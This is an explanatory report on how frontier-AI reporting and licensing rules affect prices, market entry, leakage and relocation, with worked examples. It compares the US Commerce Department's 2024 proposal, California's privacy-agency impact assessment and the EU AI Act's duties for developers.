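# Second-order effects of frontier AI reporting and licensing rules: prices, entry, availability and relocation

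## How an impact assessment traces a rule from obligation to wider effects

Several governments now regulate the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Under a reporting rule, a developer must give a government information, such as its plans for a training run or the results of safety tests, but does not need permission to proceed. A licensing rule requires the developer to get a government's permission before it trains, releases or exports a model. Legislators often limit these rules to models above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), because computation is easier to measure than capability and few companies can pay for the largest training runs.

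A rule's direct obligation is the filing or wait for approval that it requires. Companies, customers and other governments then respond. A developer may raise its prices, hold a model back from one country or move its computers to another. A start-up may decide not to enter the market, and a foreign government may copy the rule or try to attract companies that dislike it. These responses are second-order effects. Much of the argument over AI rules is about them, since the obligation itself often costs little to meet.

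Officials estimate both kinds of effect in a regulatory impact assessment, which sets out the costs and benefits of a rule before its adoption.

### The steps, and the guidance behind them

An assessment starts from a baseline, a description of what would happen without the rule, to avoid counting work that companies would have done anyway. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten developers train models above the threshold and that a yearly report takes each of them 2,000 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. The total cost is $2 million a year. But if four of the ten already write nearly the same report for another government, and need only 200 hours to adapt it, the rule adds $1.28 million.

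So far the analyst has listed the obligations, estimated their cost for one company and multiplied by the number of companies. Estimating how companies will respond is harder, because their responses can change how many of them the rule covers. One of the ten may stop its training run just under the threshold. The total compliance bill then falls, but it doesn't include the real loss, which is a less capable model. The analyst then traces how these responses affect people the rule never mentions, such as customers, employees and would-be competitors.

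In the United States this practice rests on presidential orders. President Reagan told agencies in 1981 to regulate only where the economic benefits outweigh the costs, and President Clinton replaced his order in 1993 with the White House's *Executive Order #12866*. Later administrations kept it, and the current one has formally endorsed it, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. Agencies must weigh the available alternatives, including not regulating. A rule counts as "significant" if, among other grounds, it is likely to have an annual effect of $100 million or more, or to materially harm productivity, competition or jobs. Entry by new firms is not named in that list, but an analyst would normally treat it under competition.

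The order binds only agencies, so Congress can pass a statute without an assessment. It also exempts rules that concern a military or foreign affairs function, unless they cover procurement or the import or export of non-defense goods. An agency that licensed AI models on national-security grounds might therefore not have to assess the rule, depending on how it framed it.

The working manual for impact assessments is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The office issued it in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 until the office rescinded it in February 2025, according to the chronology in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The White House (2025) had ordered the reversal in the same document as its "ten-for-one" deregulation policy. The 2003 version is back in force, so an assessment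 from 2024 may follow the rescinded one.

The choice of manual matters especially for second-order effects. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, points to the treatment of foreign effects. Under the 2003 text, analysts focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. If a training run moves from Texas to Singapore, they count the loss to Texas in the main analysis and report Singapore's gain separately. The discount rate also matters, because the effects of lost entry or a lost industry appear years after the filing fees. Cordes gives the default rate as 7% in the 2003 text and 1.7% in the 2023 draft. A loss of $100 million ten years from now is worth about $51 million today at 7% and about $84 million at 1.7%.

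California's template is more explicit about entry. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the state's privacy agency, has separate headings for jobs, incentives to innovate, the creation or elimination of businesses within California, their competitive position, investment, and the extent to which businesses pass costs on to others. The European Commission's 2021 Better Regulation guidelines call for estimates of effects on competitiveness, employment and small firms, and in 2023 the Commission added a dedicated competitiveness check. None of this guidance includes the mechanism by which an obligation produces wider effects, so the analyst has to take it from economics.

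### What a licence costs that a report does not

A report costs the hours that go into it, plus some risk that confidential information leaks. A licence costs those hours too, and in addition the developer has to wait and may hear no. Its expected cost to one developer is

A + (1 − r) × W + r × V

where A is the paperwork, r the chance of refusal, W the profit lost by waiting for an approval that does come, and V the profit lost if it does not.

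In a hypothetical case, a new model would earn $50 million a month for twelve months, until a better one displaces it. The application costs $1 million, approval takes two months, and officials refuse one application in fifty. The developer loses $100 million in earnings if the model is approved and $600 million if it is refused. The expected total cost is $111 million: $1 million for the application, $98 million for delay (98% of $100 million) and $12 million for refusal (2% of $600 million). An assessment of a licensing rule that counted only the hours spent on forms would miss more than 99% of this cost.

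The $100 million figure depends on the rival model arriving on its original date. If every competitor must also wait two months, the better model comes two months late too, and the developer still gets close to its twelve months of sales. The delay then falls on customers, who get both models later. The private cost of a licence is therefore highest when some competitors don't need one because they are abroad or below the threshold. A reporting rule can also begin to work like a licence if officials tend to object after reading reports, because a prudent developer will then wait for their reaction before releasing a model.

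### Prices

Cordes distinguishes a regulation's initial impact from its economic incidence, meaning who ends up paying. Producers may pay the cost at first, then shift it backward to workers through lower wages or forward to consumers through higher prices. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that reaches customers as a higher price.

Take a cost of t on every unit sold. An identity check on each customer request would be such a cost, since developers commonly bill by the token, a short fragment of text. In a competitive market buyers respond to the price p, but sellers keep only p − t. The price settles where demand at p equals supply at p − t, and for a small t this gives

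pass-through = ε_S ÷ (ε_S + ε_D)

Here ε_S is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers expand output when the price rises 1%, and ε_D is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If ε_S is 3 and ε_D is 1, pass-through is three quarters, and a new cost of 40 cents per million tokens raises the price by 30 cents. When developers can easily rent more chips, supply is elastic and customers pay most of the cost. Sellers absorb most of it when the data centres are full, because they can't expand output much even at a higher price.

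A report, by contrast, adds a fixed cost, because the developer files the same document whether its model answers a million questions or a trillion. Profit is (p − c) × q(p) − F, where c is the cost of a unit, q is the quantity sold at price p and F is the fixed cost. Changing F does not change which price is most profitable, so a developer that could gain by charging more would have done so before the rule. Suppose a developer would earn $80 million at a price of $10 and $90 million at $12. After a filing cost of $1 million, it would earn $79 million or $89 million, so $12 is still the better price.

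Because the cost of reporting is fixed, a claim that a reporting rule will raise prices in the short run needs a further explanation, for instance that the reports lead the developer to change how it serves each request. Over a longer period, the fixed cost can still raise prices by reducing the number of competitors.

### Entry

Economists often study this with the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the market price follows from the total. Let the price be a − bQ, where Q is total output, and let each of n identical firms have unit cost c. Each then earns (a − c)² ÷ [b(n + 1)²] before fixed costs. Under free entry, firms keep arriving until that sum only just covers F. Solving for the number of firms gives

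n + 1 = (a − c) ÷ √(bF)

So n + 1 is proportional to 1/√F, and a 1% rise in the fixed cost F lowers it by about 0.5%. The percentage fall is smaller than the percentage rise in cost because each firm that leaves makes the market more profitable for those that remain, which slows further departures.

Firms come in whole numbers, so real markets adjust less smoothly than the formula implies. Suppose a − c is 100 and b is 1. Four firms earn 400 each before fixed costs; five would earn 278. If the fixed cost F is 361, there is room for four. If F rises by 10%, to 397, all four stay. If it rises by another 10%, to 437, one leaves, and the remaining three charge 25 above unit cost, up from 20. The higher fixed cost therefore raises prices in a step, and only after a delay. An observer who looked only at the first increase would correctly conclude that it had no effect on entry, but that conclusion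 would not hold for the second.

The size of F before the rule matters at least as much as the cost of the rule. If entry at the frontier takes $1 billion, a report costing $1 million raises the fixed cost by 0.1% and lowers n + 1 by 0.05%, which is far too little to detect. The $111 million licence in the earlier example raises the fixed cost by about 11% and lowers n + 1 by about 5%.

The model unrealistically assumes that all firms are identical. A large developer already employs lawyers and knows the officials, so the same licence may cost a newcomer more. Incumbents can then gain overall from a rule that burdens them, and may lobby for it. A compute threshold counteracts this advantage by exempting small entrants until they reach it, but it also gives them a reason to stay just below it.

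### Leakage and the relocation test

Both calculations cover only domestic effects. Leakage is the increase in the regulated activity abroad, as a share of the reduction at home. Suppose a rule cuts the number of large training runs in a country from 20 a year to 14, and the number abroad rises from 10 to 13. Leakage appears to be three out of six, or 50%, and the world total falls by three, half of what the domestic figures suggest. But the foreign figure must also be compared with what would have happened without the rule. If foreign developers would have reached 12 runs anyway, the rule caused only one of the extra three, and leakage is about 17%. Before-and-after comparisons tend to overstate leakage in any industry that is growing everywhere, as AI is.

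Leakage can occur without any company moving, because customers can switch to a foreign supplier. Relocation is narrower and occurs when a developer moves its headquarters, staff, computing or legal seat to another jurisdiction. Computing is easier to move than staff, since a developer can rent servers abroad by signing a contract but would have to persuade several hundred people to emigrate to move a research team.

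Whether moving helps depends on what triggers the rule. A location-based rule applies because an activity, such as training, takes place in the territory. A market-access rule applies to anyone who offers a model there, wherever it was developed. In both cases the test is the same. Moving pays only if

cost avoided > moving costs + lost sales + (chance of being blocked × loss if blocked)

The last term accounts for the chance that the home government objects to losing the company and blocks the move, using tools such as export controls or conditions on investment. The figures in the table below are invented and are in millions of dollars, summed over the years the company considers. Complying with the rule costs $400 million, and the home government has a 5% chance of blocking the move, which would cost the company $2 billion.

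| | Location-based rule: move, keep selling | Market-access rule: move, keep selling | Market-access rule: move and give up the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost avoided | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Moving costs | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Lost sales | 100 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Expected loss from blocking | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Net gain from moving | +50 | −350 | −2,850 |

Under the location-based rule, the company leaves, but leaving is only slightly better than staying. If the chance of blocking were 10% instead of 5%, the expected loss from blocking would double to $200 million and the company would stay. Under the market-access rule, the company would still have to comply after moving, because it would still sell in the territory. It can avoid the rule only by giving up that market, which doesn't require moving. Stopping sales while keeping its offices where they are would cost a net $2.6 billion,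 which is less than the cost of stopping sales and moving.

In a small market, however, a company would be better off withdrawing if sales there were worth $250 million and compliance still cost $400 million. Market-access rules can therefore lead companies to stop offering their products in a market, while location-based rules can lead them to move staff and computing elsewhere. Anyone predicting that "companies will leave" should specify which of the two they mean.

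### The government's next move

The relocation test treats the rule as settled. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold instead describe AI regulation as a four-step game between governments and companies. First, a government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its reach, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Finally, a company that finds the rule too costly can withdraw from the market.

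A company may decide not to relocate once it considers how the government might respond. In the table, moving away from the location-based rule avoids $400 million and costs $350 million. But if the government responds by extending the rule to everyone who sells in its territory, the company will have paid to move and will still have to comply. If the chance of an extension is above one in eight, the expected saving is less than $350 million and the move is no longer worth its cost. A location-based rule that looks easy to escape can still keep companies from leaving, because they expect the government to turn it into a market-access rule if they try.

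Lancieri and colleagues derive four possible outcomes within one country: no regulation, compliance, partial evasion (some companies comply while others keep their products on sale without complying) and withdrawal (their example is Google and Meta leaving China over its censorship laws). Among several countries, the result may be separate regimes in which governments tolerate some evasion, negotiated harmonisation, the spread of one country's rule to the rest, or a set of closed national markets. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) describes the underlying dilemma as a trade-off between arbitrage, where companies exploit differences between countries' laws, and fragmentation, where the laws differ so much that companies lose the savings from serving everyone with one product.

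The framework is useful for ordering the choices, but it cannot be used to predict how often each ending should occur, because nobody has measured the payoffs and each ending is possible under some set of them. Lancieri and colleagues do forecast "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules for matters such as computing and training data and cooperate selectively elsewhere. They base that forecast more on their reading of current politics than on the game.

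The game explains why threats to leave are weak evidence. A company that fails the relocation test by a wide margin can still gain from saying that it will go, if the government believes it and softens the rule before the second step. Making the threat takes only a press statement, and lawmakers cannot check it against the company's figures. Of a forecast in an impact assessment, a threat during the passage of a bill and a departure after its adoption, only the departure shows that moving was profitable, or that the company believed it would be.

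### When one market's rule becomes everyone's

Companies sometimes respond to a strict rule by following it everywhere. This is called the California effect, or the Brussels effect when the European Union wrote the rule. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* traces the older name to the political scientist David Vogel, who coined it in 1995, and separates two versions. In the de jure version, other governments copy the law. Congress let California set stricter car-emission standards in 1970 and raised the national standards to California's level in 1990. By 1994, twelve eastern states were asking to adopt California's newer standards. In the de facto version, companies apply the rule elsewhere even though no other government has adopted it. Since a 1986 ballot measure, products sold in California must carry warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects.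 Many manufacturers print the warning on everything they make, because separating the products bound for California would cost more than the labels.

Josephson takes the conditions from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* lists five. The market must be large compared with the alternatives. The government needs the capacity to detect and punish violations, and the political will to set strict standards. The target must be inelastic, meaning that nobody can escape the rule by moving the regulated thing elsewhere. Production must be non-divisible, meaning that making one compliant version for the whole world is cheaper than making two versions.

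Market size and inelasticity correspond to terms in the relocation test, since a large market makes the lost sales large and an inelastic target makes the avoided cost zero. Bradford attributes the EU's success in exporting product rules, and its failure to export human-rights norms, to its ability to refuse entry to a product and its lack of much influence over people who never enter its market. By the same reasoning, a rule on training inside a territory is unlikely to spread, while a rule on models offered for sale there is more likely to.

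Non-divisibility is the doubtful condition for AI. Josephson, writing while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, put the chance of a California effect at about 20% for a Californian rule requiring safety features in any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The figure was about 80% for rules on training data and for risk-based rules like the EU's. One reason for the low estimate was a lack of public will to regulate large models, but that reason is weaker since California passed a frontier-model law in 2025. The other was forking, where a developer saves a copy of the model before training crosses the threshold, sells that copy in California, and sells the fully trained one everywhere else. The percentages are one researcher's judgement and are not based on data. The forking argument is sound, but it applies only to duties that attach to the product. Once a developer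 has written a safety report for one government, sending it to another or publishing it costs almost nothing, so reporting may spread more easily than the safety features Josephson considered. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that a Brussels effect is likely for AI regulation, at least in the short to medium term, because governments tie AI so closely to security and industrial policy.

All of these conditions presuppose a seller seeking access to the market. For an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for others to download, run and modify, this holds only until publication. A government can forbid the release or fine the developer for it, but refusing market access afterwards has little effect on the copies, which run on users' own machines and need no further sale.

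## Two official assessments compared: the 2024 US reporting proposal and California's automated-decision rules

In late summer 2024, the US Commerce Department and California's privacy regulator each published estimates of what a new technology rule would cost. The Commerce Department estimated only the hours that AI developers would spend on reports. The California regulator hired economists to estimate how its rules would affect jobs, investment and trade with other states. Those rules cover far more than frontier AI, but the assessment shows how officials have tried to estimate second-order effects.

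### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

On 11 September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule for frontier developers (Federal Register, 2024). President Biden had called for the rule in an executive order of October 2023. The bureau based its authority to require answers on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that national defence depends on.

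The 2024 US proposal would require a report for a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or for acquiring or building a computing cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run below their theoretical peak, so they would take longer.

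A company that had done either, or planned to within six months, would notify the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then send questions about training plans, security, who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and safety test results. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The proposal gave the bureau no power to stop a training run.

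The bureau expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents and thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost each company about $50,000 a year and the whole industry $750,000. If the same total were split among only five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours, at a cost of $150,000.

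The proposal doesn't break down the 5,000 hours. The bureau had a possible source of data in the mandatory survey it sent developers on the same subjects in January 2024, but it didn't report how long they took to complete the survey.

The rest of the assessment dealt with small businesses. The department certified that the rule would not significantly affect them, because businesses with annual revenue of $47 million or less were unlikely to have that much computing power. It did not estimate effects on prices, entry, foreign competitors or where data centres are built. It classed the rule as "significant" under the executive order on regulatory review but did not say which criterion the rule met. The $100 million criterion is very unlikely to have been the reason.

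Leaving out prices and entry was defensible on the bureau's own figures. A report is a fixed cost, and $50,000 is 0.005% of the $1 billion frontier entry cost assumed in the earlier free-entry example. The bureau's estimate of hours could be ten times too low without changing that conclusion. Leaving out what the government would do with the answers is harder to defend. The bureau wanted them partly to judge whether it should act to make models safer or more secure, and the prospect of such action can make a reporting rule work like a licence.

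The bureau also didn't discuss how the rule's scope would affect competition. The rule would have applied to companies incorporated in the United States, including their foreign branches, and to US citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the country. A Californian developer that trained its model in Singapore would still have had to report, but a French developer selling to Americans from Paris would not. The duty to report would therefore have depended mainly on the developer's nationality, so the rule fits neither the location-based nor the market-access type. Developers could not have avoided reporting by moving their computers abroad, and moving a frontier developer's legal seat to save $50,000 a year would have made no sense.

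### What the commenters wanted

Industry's objections were mostly practical. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body, wanted reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. It calculated the same average of 333 hours and called it a vast underestimate, but gave no alternative figure. It also objected to sending the notifications by email and asked for an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. Confidentiality may matter more than the hours, because competitors would learn from a leaked notification about training runs planned for the next six months. CCIA didn't predict that its members would raise prices or leave the country.

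*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule to Establish AI Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, called computation a poor measure of risk and argued that the rule would burden open-source projects most. Some of these projects have contributors in several countries and no clear owner, so it's hard to say who should report on the ownership and possession of the model weights.

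The worry seems exaggerated for most volunteers. The threshold applied to a single training run, so someone making modest changes to a published model would stay far below it, and whoever pays for a run of 10^26 operations is usually easy to identify. But the question about possession is hard for the original developer to answer, because it cannot know who holds the weights once it has published them.

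The comment period closed in October 2024. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect the reports. The quarterly filings had not begun, so there is no record to check the 5,000-hour estimate against.

### How California got from $3.5 billion to 98,000 jobs

California's rules implement the state's Consumer Privacy Act. They require businesses to audit their cybersecurity, to assess the risks of certain uses of personal information, and to let people opt out of having software make important decisions about them, such as whether to hire them. They apply to businesses with revenue above about $28 million, and to smaller businesses that buy or sell a lot of personal information.

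The California Privacy Protection Agency's August 2024 *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* estimates that the rules would affect 52,326 businesses and cost $3.5 billion in the first year. That includes $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits, $835 million for the duties on automated decisions, $369 million for updates to existing privacy rules and $207 million for risk assessments. The estimated total falls to $900 million in the second year, and the average ongoing cost is $1.0 billion a year.

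California's first-year cost works out at about $67,000 per business, not far from the $50,000 a year for a frontier developer under the federal proposal. California's total is more than 4,000 times larger mainly because its rules cover about 3,500 times as many businesses. Both assessments used a similar method, multiplying estimated hours by a wage. For California's audits, risk assessments and automated-decision rules, the ongoing cost is between 15% and 30% of the first-year cost. The California agency apparently applied one ratio to three quite different duties instead of estimating each separately.

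Behnke and colleagues, the economists who prepared the full assessment, then put the costs and expected savings into a computable general equilibrium model. Such a model divides an economy into sectors (here 50), uses equations to describe what each one buys, makes and sells, and solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in all of them. The economists ran it for 2027 to 2036 with and without the rules.

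In the first year, investment in California is $31 billion lower with the rules, output is $50 billion lower, and the state's gross product is $27 billion lower. The state has 98,000 fewer full-time jobs, less than half a percent of the total. Compliance costs reduce profits, so businesses invest less, which lowers output and employment.

The fall in investment is almost nine times the compliance cost. Behnke and colleagues say this is because investment responds to profit, which changes by a much larger percentage than revenue. For a hypothetical business with $100 million in revenue and $5 million in profit, a new cost of $1 million equals 1% of revenue but 20% of profit.

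The model also assumes that businesses expect current prices and quantities to continue, so they don't foresee that costs will fall by about three quarters in the second year. This probably enlarges the result, because a real company that knew most of the expense was a one-off would have less reason to cancel a factory or a data centre. The ninefold ratio comes from the model's equations, not from a measurement of how businesses invested after an earlier privacy law, so it shouldn't be applied to AI developers.

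In later years the savings, which all come from reduced cybercrime, exceed the costs. The losses turn into gains, and by the tenth year the state has 233,000 more jobs than it would have had without the rules.

### Firms that move and rivals elsewhere

The assessment estimates how much business California would lose to other states. In the information and finance sectors, demand from Californians falls by less than supply from Californian companies, and outside sellers fill the gap. Behnke and colleagues call this gap leakage and find it modest. The sectors' revenue in the state drops by an average of less than 0.1% a year.

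This result depends heavily on how easily buyers can switch. The model treats a Californian product and an outside one as different goods even when they belong to the same category, so customers switch only partly when one becomes more expensive. This assumption may fit wine better than cloud software. The modellers set the degree of switching for each category.

The model also assigns costs to the wrong set of companies. The agency counted only what California businesses would pay, but the rules also apply to out-of-state companies that sell to Californians. In the model, these competitors seem to gain customers because they avoid a cost that many of them would have to pay. The model therefore probably overstates how much business Californian companies would lose at home. It could understate their losses in other states, where they compete with companies that have no Californian customers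 and so don't have to comply.

The model doesn't cover relocation because it represents sectors rather than individual companies. It assumes that workers and capital shift fairly easily between activities, but it can't show a company moving its headquarters to Texas. Behnke and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the company-level data to predict such adjustments, and that the model leaves out "second-order behavioral impacts". The omission matters little for a company with many customers in California, though, because these are market-access rules, which would still apply if the company moved.

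The model omits entry for a more technical reason. It assumes that every sector has competitive supply and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling a company's inputs doubles its output. These assumptions rule out fixed costs, so the model cannot show an audit bill driving out small companies while large ones absorb it. The assessment mentions industry consolidation as a possibility, but bases this on reasoning outside the model.

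The rulemaking record contains one claim of a business leaving California. In a December 2024 public comment to the California Privacy Protection Agency, the owner of a small virtual-assistant business wrote that it had stopped operating in the state because of "stringent regulations". The claim is unverified. The new rules were still a proposal at the time, so it could at most be evidence about the effects of earlier rules.

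### The Chamber of Commerce's critique

The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that would have to comply, commissioned a review of the state's assessment from Capitol Matrix Consulting. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, concluded that the rules would probably cause the state a net loss. They thought the assessment underestimated the costs and greatly overestimated the savings.

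They objected that the agency had counted wages but not benefits such as health insurance and pensions, which add 30% or more. They also considered its auditor rates too low, including $150 an hour for an outside audit of a mid-sized company. More important for second-order effects, they listed responses the agency had left out. A business whose customers opt out of automated decisions has to keep a human process alongside the software. Out-of-state companies might stop selling to Californians, who would then have fewer choices and pay higher prices. Researchers might drop a promising project because its benefits are harder to quantify than the risk of a data breach.

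They also found that the agency's estimates were inconsistent. In its cost estimate for risk assessments, the agency attributed most abandoned projects to existing law, so the new rules changed almost nothing. But it credited the same assessments and the audits with preventing a large amount of crime when it estimated the benefits.

The most damaging criticism is that the agency miscalculated how fast cybercrime losses would grow. It divided the total percentage increase from 2016 to 2023 by the number of years, then compounded the result into the future. Losses from one type of fraud, in which criminals impersonate a business contact by email, had grown about 4.6-fold, an increase of 358%. Dividing that by eight gives 44.8% a year, but compounding this rate over the seven years between 2016 and 2023 gives 13-fold growth, nearly three times the actual growth. The rate that reproduces the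 actual growth is 24.3%. By 2036, the agency's rate multiplies the 2023 losses by about 123, and the corrected rate multiplies them by about 17.

Using corrected rates for every type of crime, Genest and Williams estimated business losses of $9.2 billion in 2036, compared with the agency's $105.2 billion. They estimated that the rules would save $6.7 billion that year, instead of $66.3 billion. Their savings figure also seems to contain an error, since applying the agency's method to $9.2 billion gives $5.8 billion. Both figures are about 90% lower than the agency's estimate of savings.

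The rest of the estimate depends on two further assumptions. The agency multiplied reported losses by five because an FBI study found that victims report only 20% of ransomware attacks. But ransomware made up about 1% of the losses in 2023, and victims may well report expensive crimes more often than cheap ones. The agency then assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of losses, a percentage it took from an IBM report on data breaches. That report compared companies by their shortage of security staff, the complexity of their systems and their compliance with regulations, none of which measures the effect of an audit.

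Even so, the correction alone doesn't produce the net loss that Genest and Williams predict. If the rules cost $1 billion a year, they would have to prevent about 2% of cybercrime losses in 2036 to break even that year with the fivefold multiplier, or about 11% without it. Nobody in this dispute had good evidence on what share of those losses, if any, mandatory audits would prevent.

Genest and Williams are less convincing when they try to quantify the missing behaviour. They cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise global output by 7%, which for California would mean about $400 billion a year by 2036, and argue that slowing adoption even slightly would cost tens of billions. But they don't estimate how much the rules would slow it. Behnke and colleagues also assume, with as little support, that the unmeasured responses would favour their own conclusion, writing that the benefits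 would be "far more dramatic" if the model could include behavioural adaptation.

### The agency's revision

The California Privacy Protection Agency initially defended its figures. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which accompanied the formal proposal, called the estimated first-year saving of $1.5 billion conservative.

In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules, limiting the duties on automated decisions to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about people. Some commenters thought the new definition was still too broad, but the agency's *FSOR Appendix B* rejects that complaint. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) then cut the estimated ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, of which audits account for 71%.

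Only part of this reduction came from the narrower rules. The agency removed some of the documentation duties for audits, which it judged would save 25% of the hours. It also decided that every business should already be following a recognised security framework under existing law, which would make an audit 30% quicker, and it moved that saving into the baseline. An audit it had estimated at 100 hours could therefore fall to 52.5 hours, with 25 hours saved by the rule change and 22.5 by the baseline change. A business without such a framework will still have to spend the 22.5 hours. Similarly, the agency now expected the duties on automated decisions to reach 5,233 businesses, or 10% of the total, a round figure it based on its "knowledge and expertise".

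The economic update doesn't mention the Capitol Matrix memo, and its revised savings suggest that the agency kept its original growth rates. The agency raised its estimate of ten-year savings from $186 billion to $282 billion and its estimate for the final year from $66.3 billion to $111 billion. It attributed the increase to the growing effect of the audits once all businesses have to do them. But the final year also moved from 2036 to 2037, and the 67% increase in final-year savings is close to the fastest annual growth rate in the original projection, 66% for corporate data breaches. Genest and Williams's correction lowered the fastest rate to 30%.

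This problem carries over to the new figures for the wider economy. The agency now expected the rules to raise gross state product by $375 billion by the tenth year. If that is an annual figure, a set of privacy and audit rules would add nearly as much to California's output as the Goldman Sachs forecast implies for all of AI. The expected first-year job loss fell only from 98,000 to 92,000, although the ten-year cost had halved. One reason may be that phasing in the audits also delayed some of the savings.

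The California Privacy Protection Agency answered "Unknown" to the questions that matter most for entry and prices in its August 2025 *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, a standard state form. These were how many businesses the rules would create, how many they would eliminate, and what costs businesses would pass on to individuals. The form also gives an estimated cost of $7.8 billion for a less stringent alternative, $3 billion more than for the stricter final rules. The agency had evidently revised its estimate for the rules but not the one for the alternative.

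### Where the numbers come from

The table sets the two assessments side by side and gives the basis for each Californian figure.

| Link in the chain | Commerce Department | California | Basis of the California figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses affected | 0 to 15 | 52,326 | Employment and business records, with estimates for businesses below the revenue threshold |
| Direct cost | $750,000 a year at an assumed $150 an hour | $4.8 billion over ten years | Wage data, multiplied by hours that rest largely on judgement |
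| Higher prices | No estimate | "Unknown" | None |
| Businesses created or closed | No estimate | "Unknown" | None |
| Sales lost to other states | No estimate | Modest (2024 version) | Assumed switching by buyers; no compliance cost for outside sellers |
| Jobs in the first year | No estimate | 92,000 fewer | Model equations, with myopic businesses |
| Savings | Described in words only | $282 billion over ten years | Reported crime losses, extrapolated, multiplied by five and reduced by an assumed 12.6% |

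The estimates draw on data mainly in the first two rows. Further down, California's figures get larger and depend more on assumptions. The Commerce Department avoided such estimates by leaving those rows empty, which was reasonable for a report costing $50,000 but would not be for a licence, whose main burdens are delay and refusal.

California's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, which forecasts that the state will have 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028 than it would without them. Counting jobs in 2028 won't confirm or refute that forecast, because the difference is less than half a percent, and an ordinary error in forecasting the state's employment could easily be as large.

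## The European Union: compliance costs, delayed models and threats to withdraw

The effects of the European Union's AI Act are easier to check than a forecast of jobs, because anyone can compare the dates when a model went on sale in Europe and in the United States. One company also made a well-known threat to leave the EU over the law more than three years ago, so there has been time to see whether it would.

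### What the Act requires of developers

The Act's rules for developers cover general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. According to Latham & Watkins' law firm guide *EU AI Act* (2025), a developer's basic duties are to keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties. Guidelines from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, include a compute threshold of 10^23 operations.

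Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. This category currently starts at 10^25 operations. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of such models at about 33 and contrasts it with the 5 to 15 providers the drafters of the detailed rules had in mind. The gap is smaller than it looks, since one provider can have several models.

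These duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters or train their models, so the Act sets conditions for access to that market.

Copyright may be an exception, because moving training abroad might still avoid some of the cost. Under recital 106, an introductory passage of the Act, developers should have a policy for following EU copyright law wherever they train. Without such a requirement, a developer could copy books and websites in a country with looser rules and sell the finished model in Europe. But recitals aren't binding, and the drafters of the detailed rules dropped a reference to recital 106 that was in earlier versions. The law firm Latham & Watkins considers it unclear whether the recital can be enforced.

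The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but only in broad terms. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in August 2025, specifies documents and deadlines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists them. A developer of a systemic-risk model writes a safety framework and confirms it at least two weeks before release. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, gives outside evaluators access, and has two days to report incidents that affect critical infrastructure. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval, so the Act is a reporting rule, although it requires far more work than the quarterly notifications in the 2024 US proposal.

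Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office another way that it complies with the Act. Much of the content was familiar to the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety policies of this kind, so any cost estimate should include those policies in its baseline. Soder and Prović see the Code mainly as a way to give legal weight to emerging international norms, rather than as an export of new European rules.

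New models have had to meet the duties since 2 August 2025, and older ones have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its power to remove a model from the market also gives developers a reason to find out its view before release, much as they would under a licence.

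### An estimate of the compliance cost

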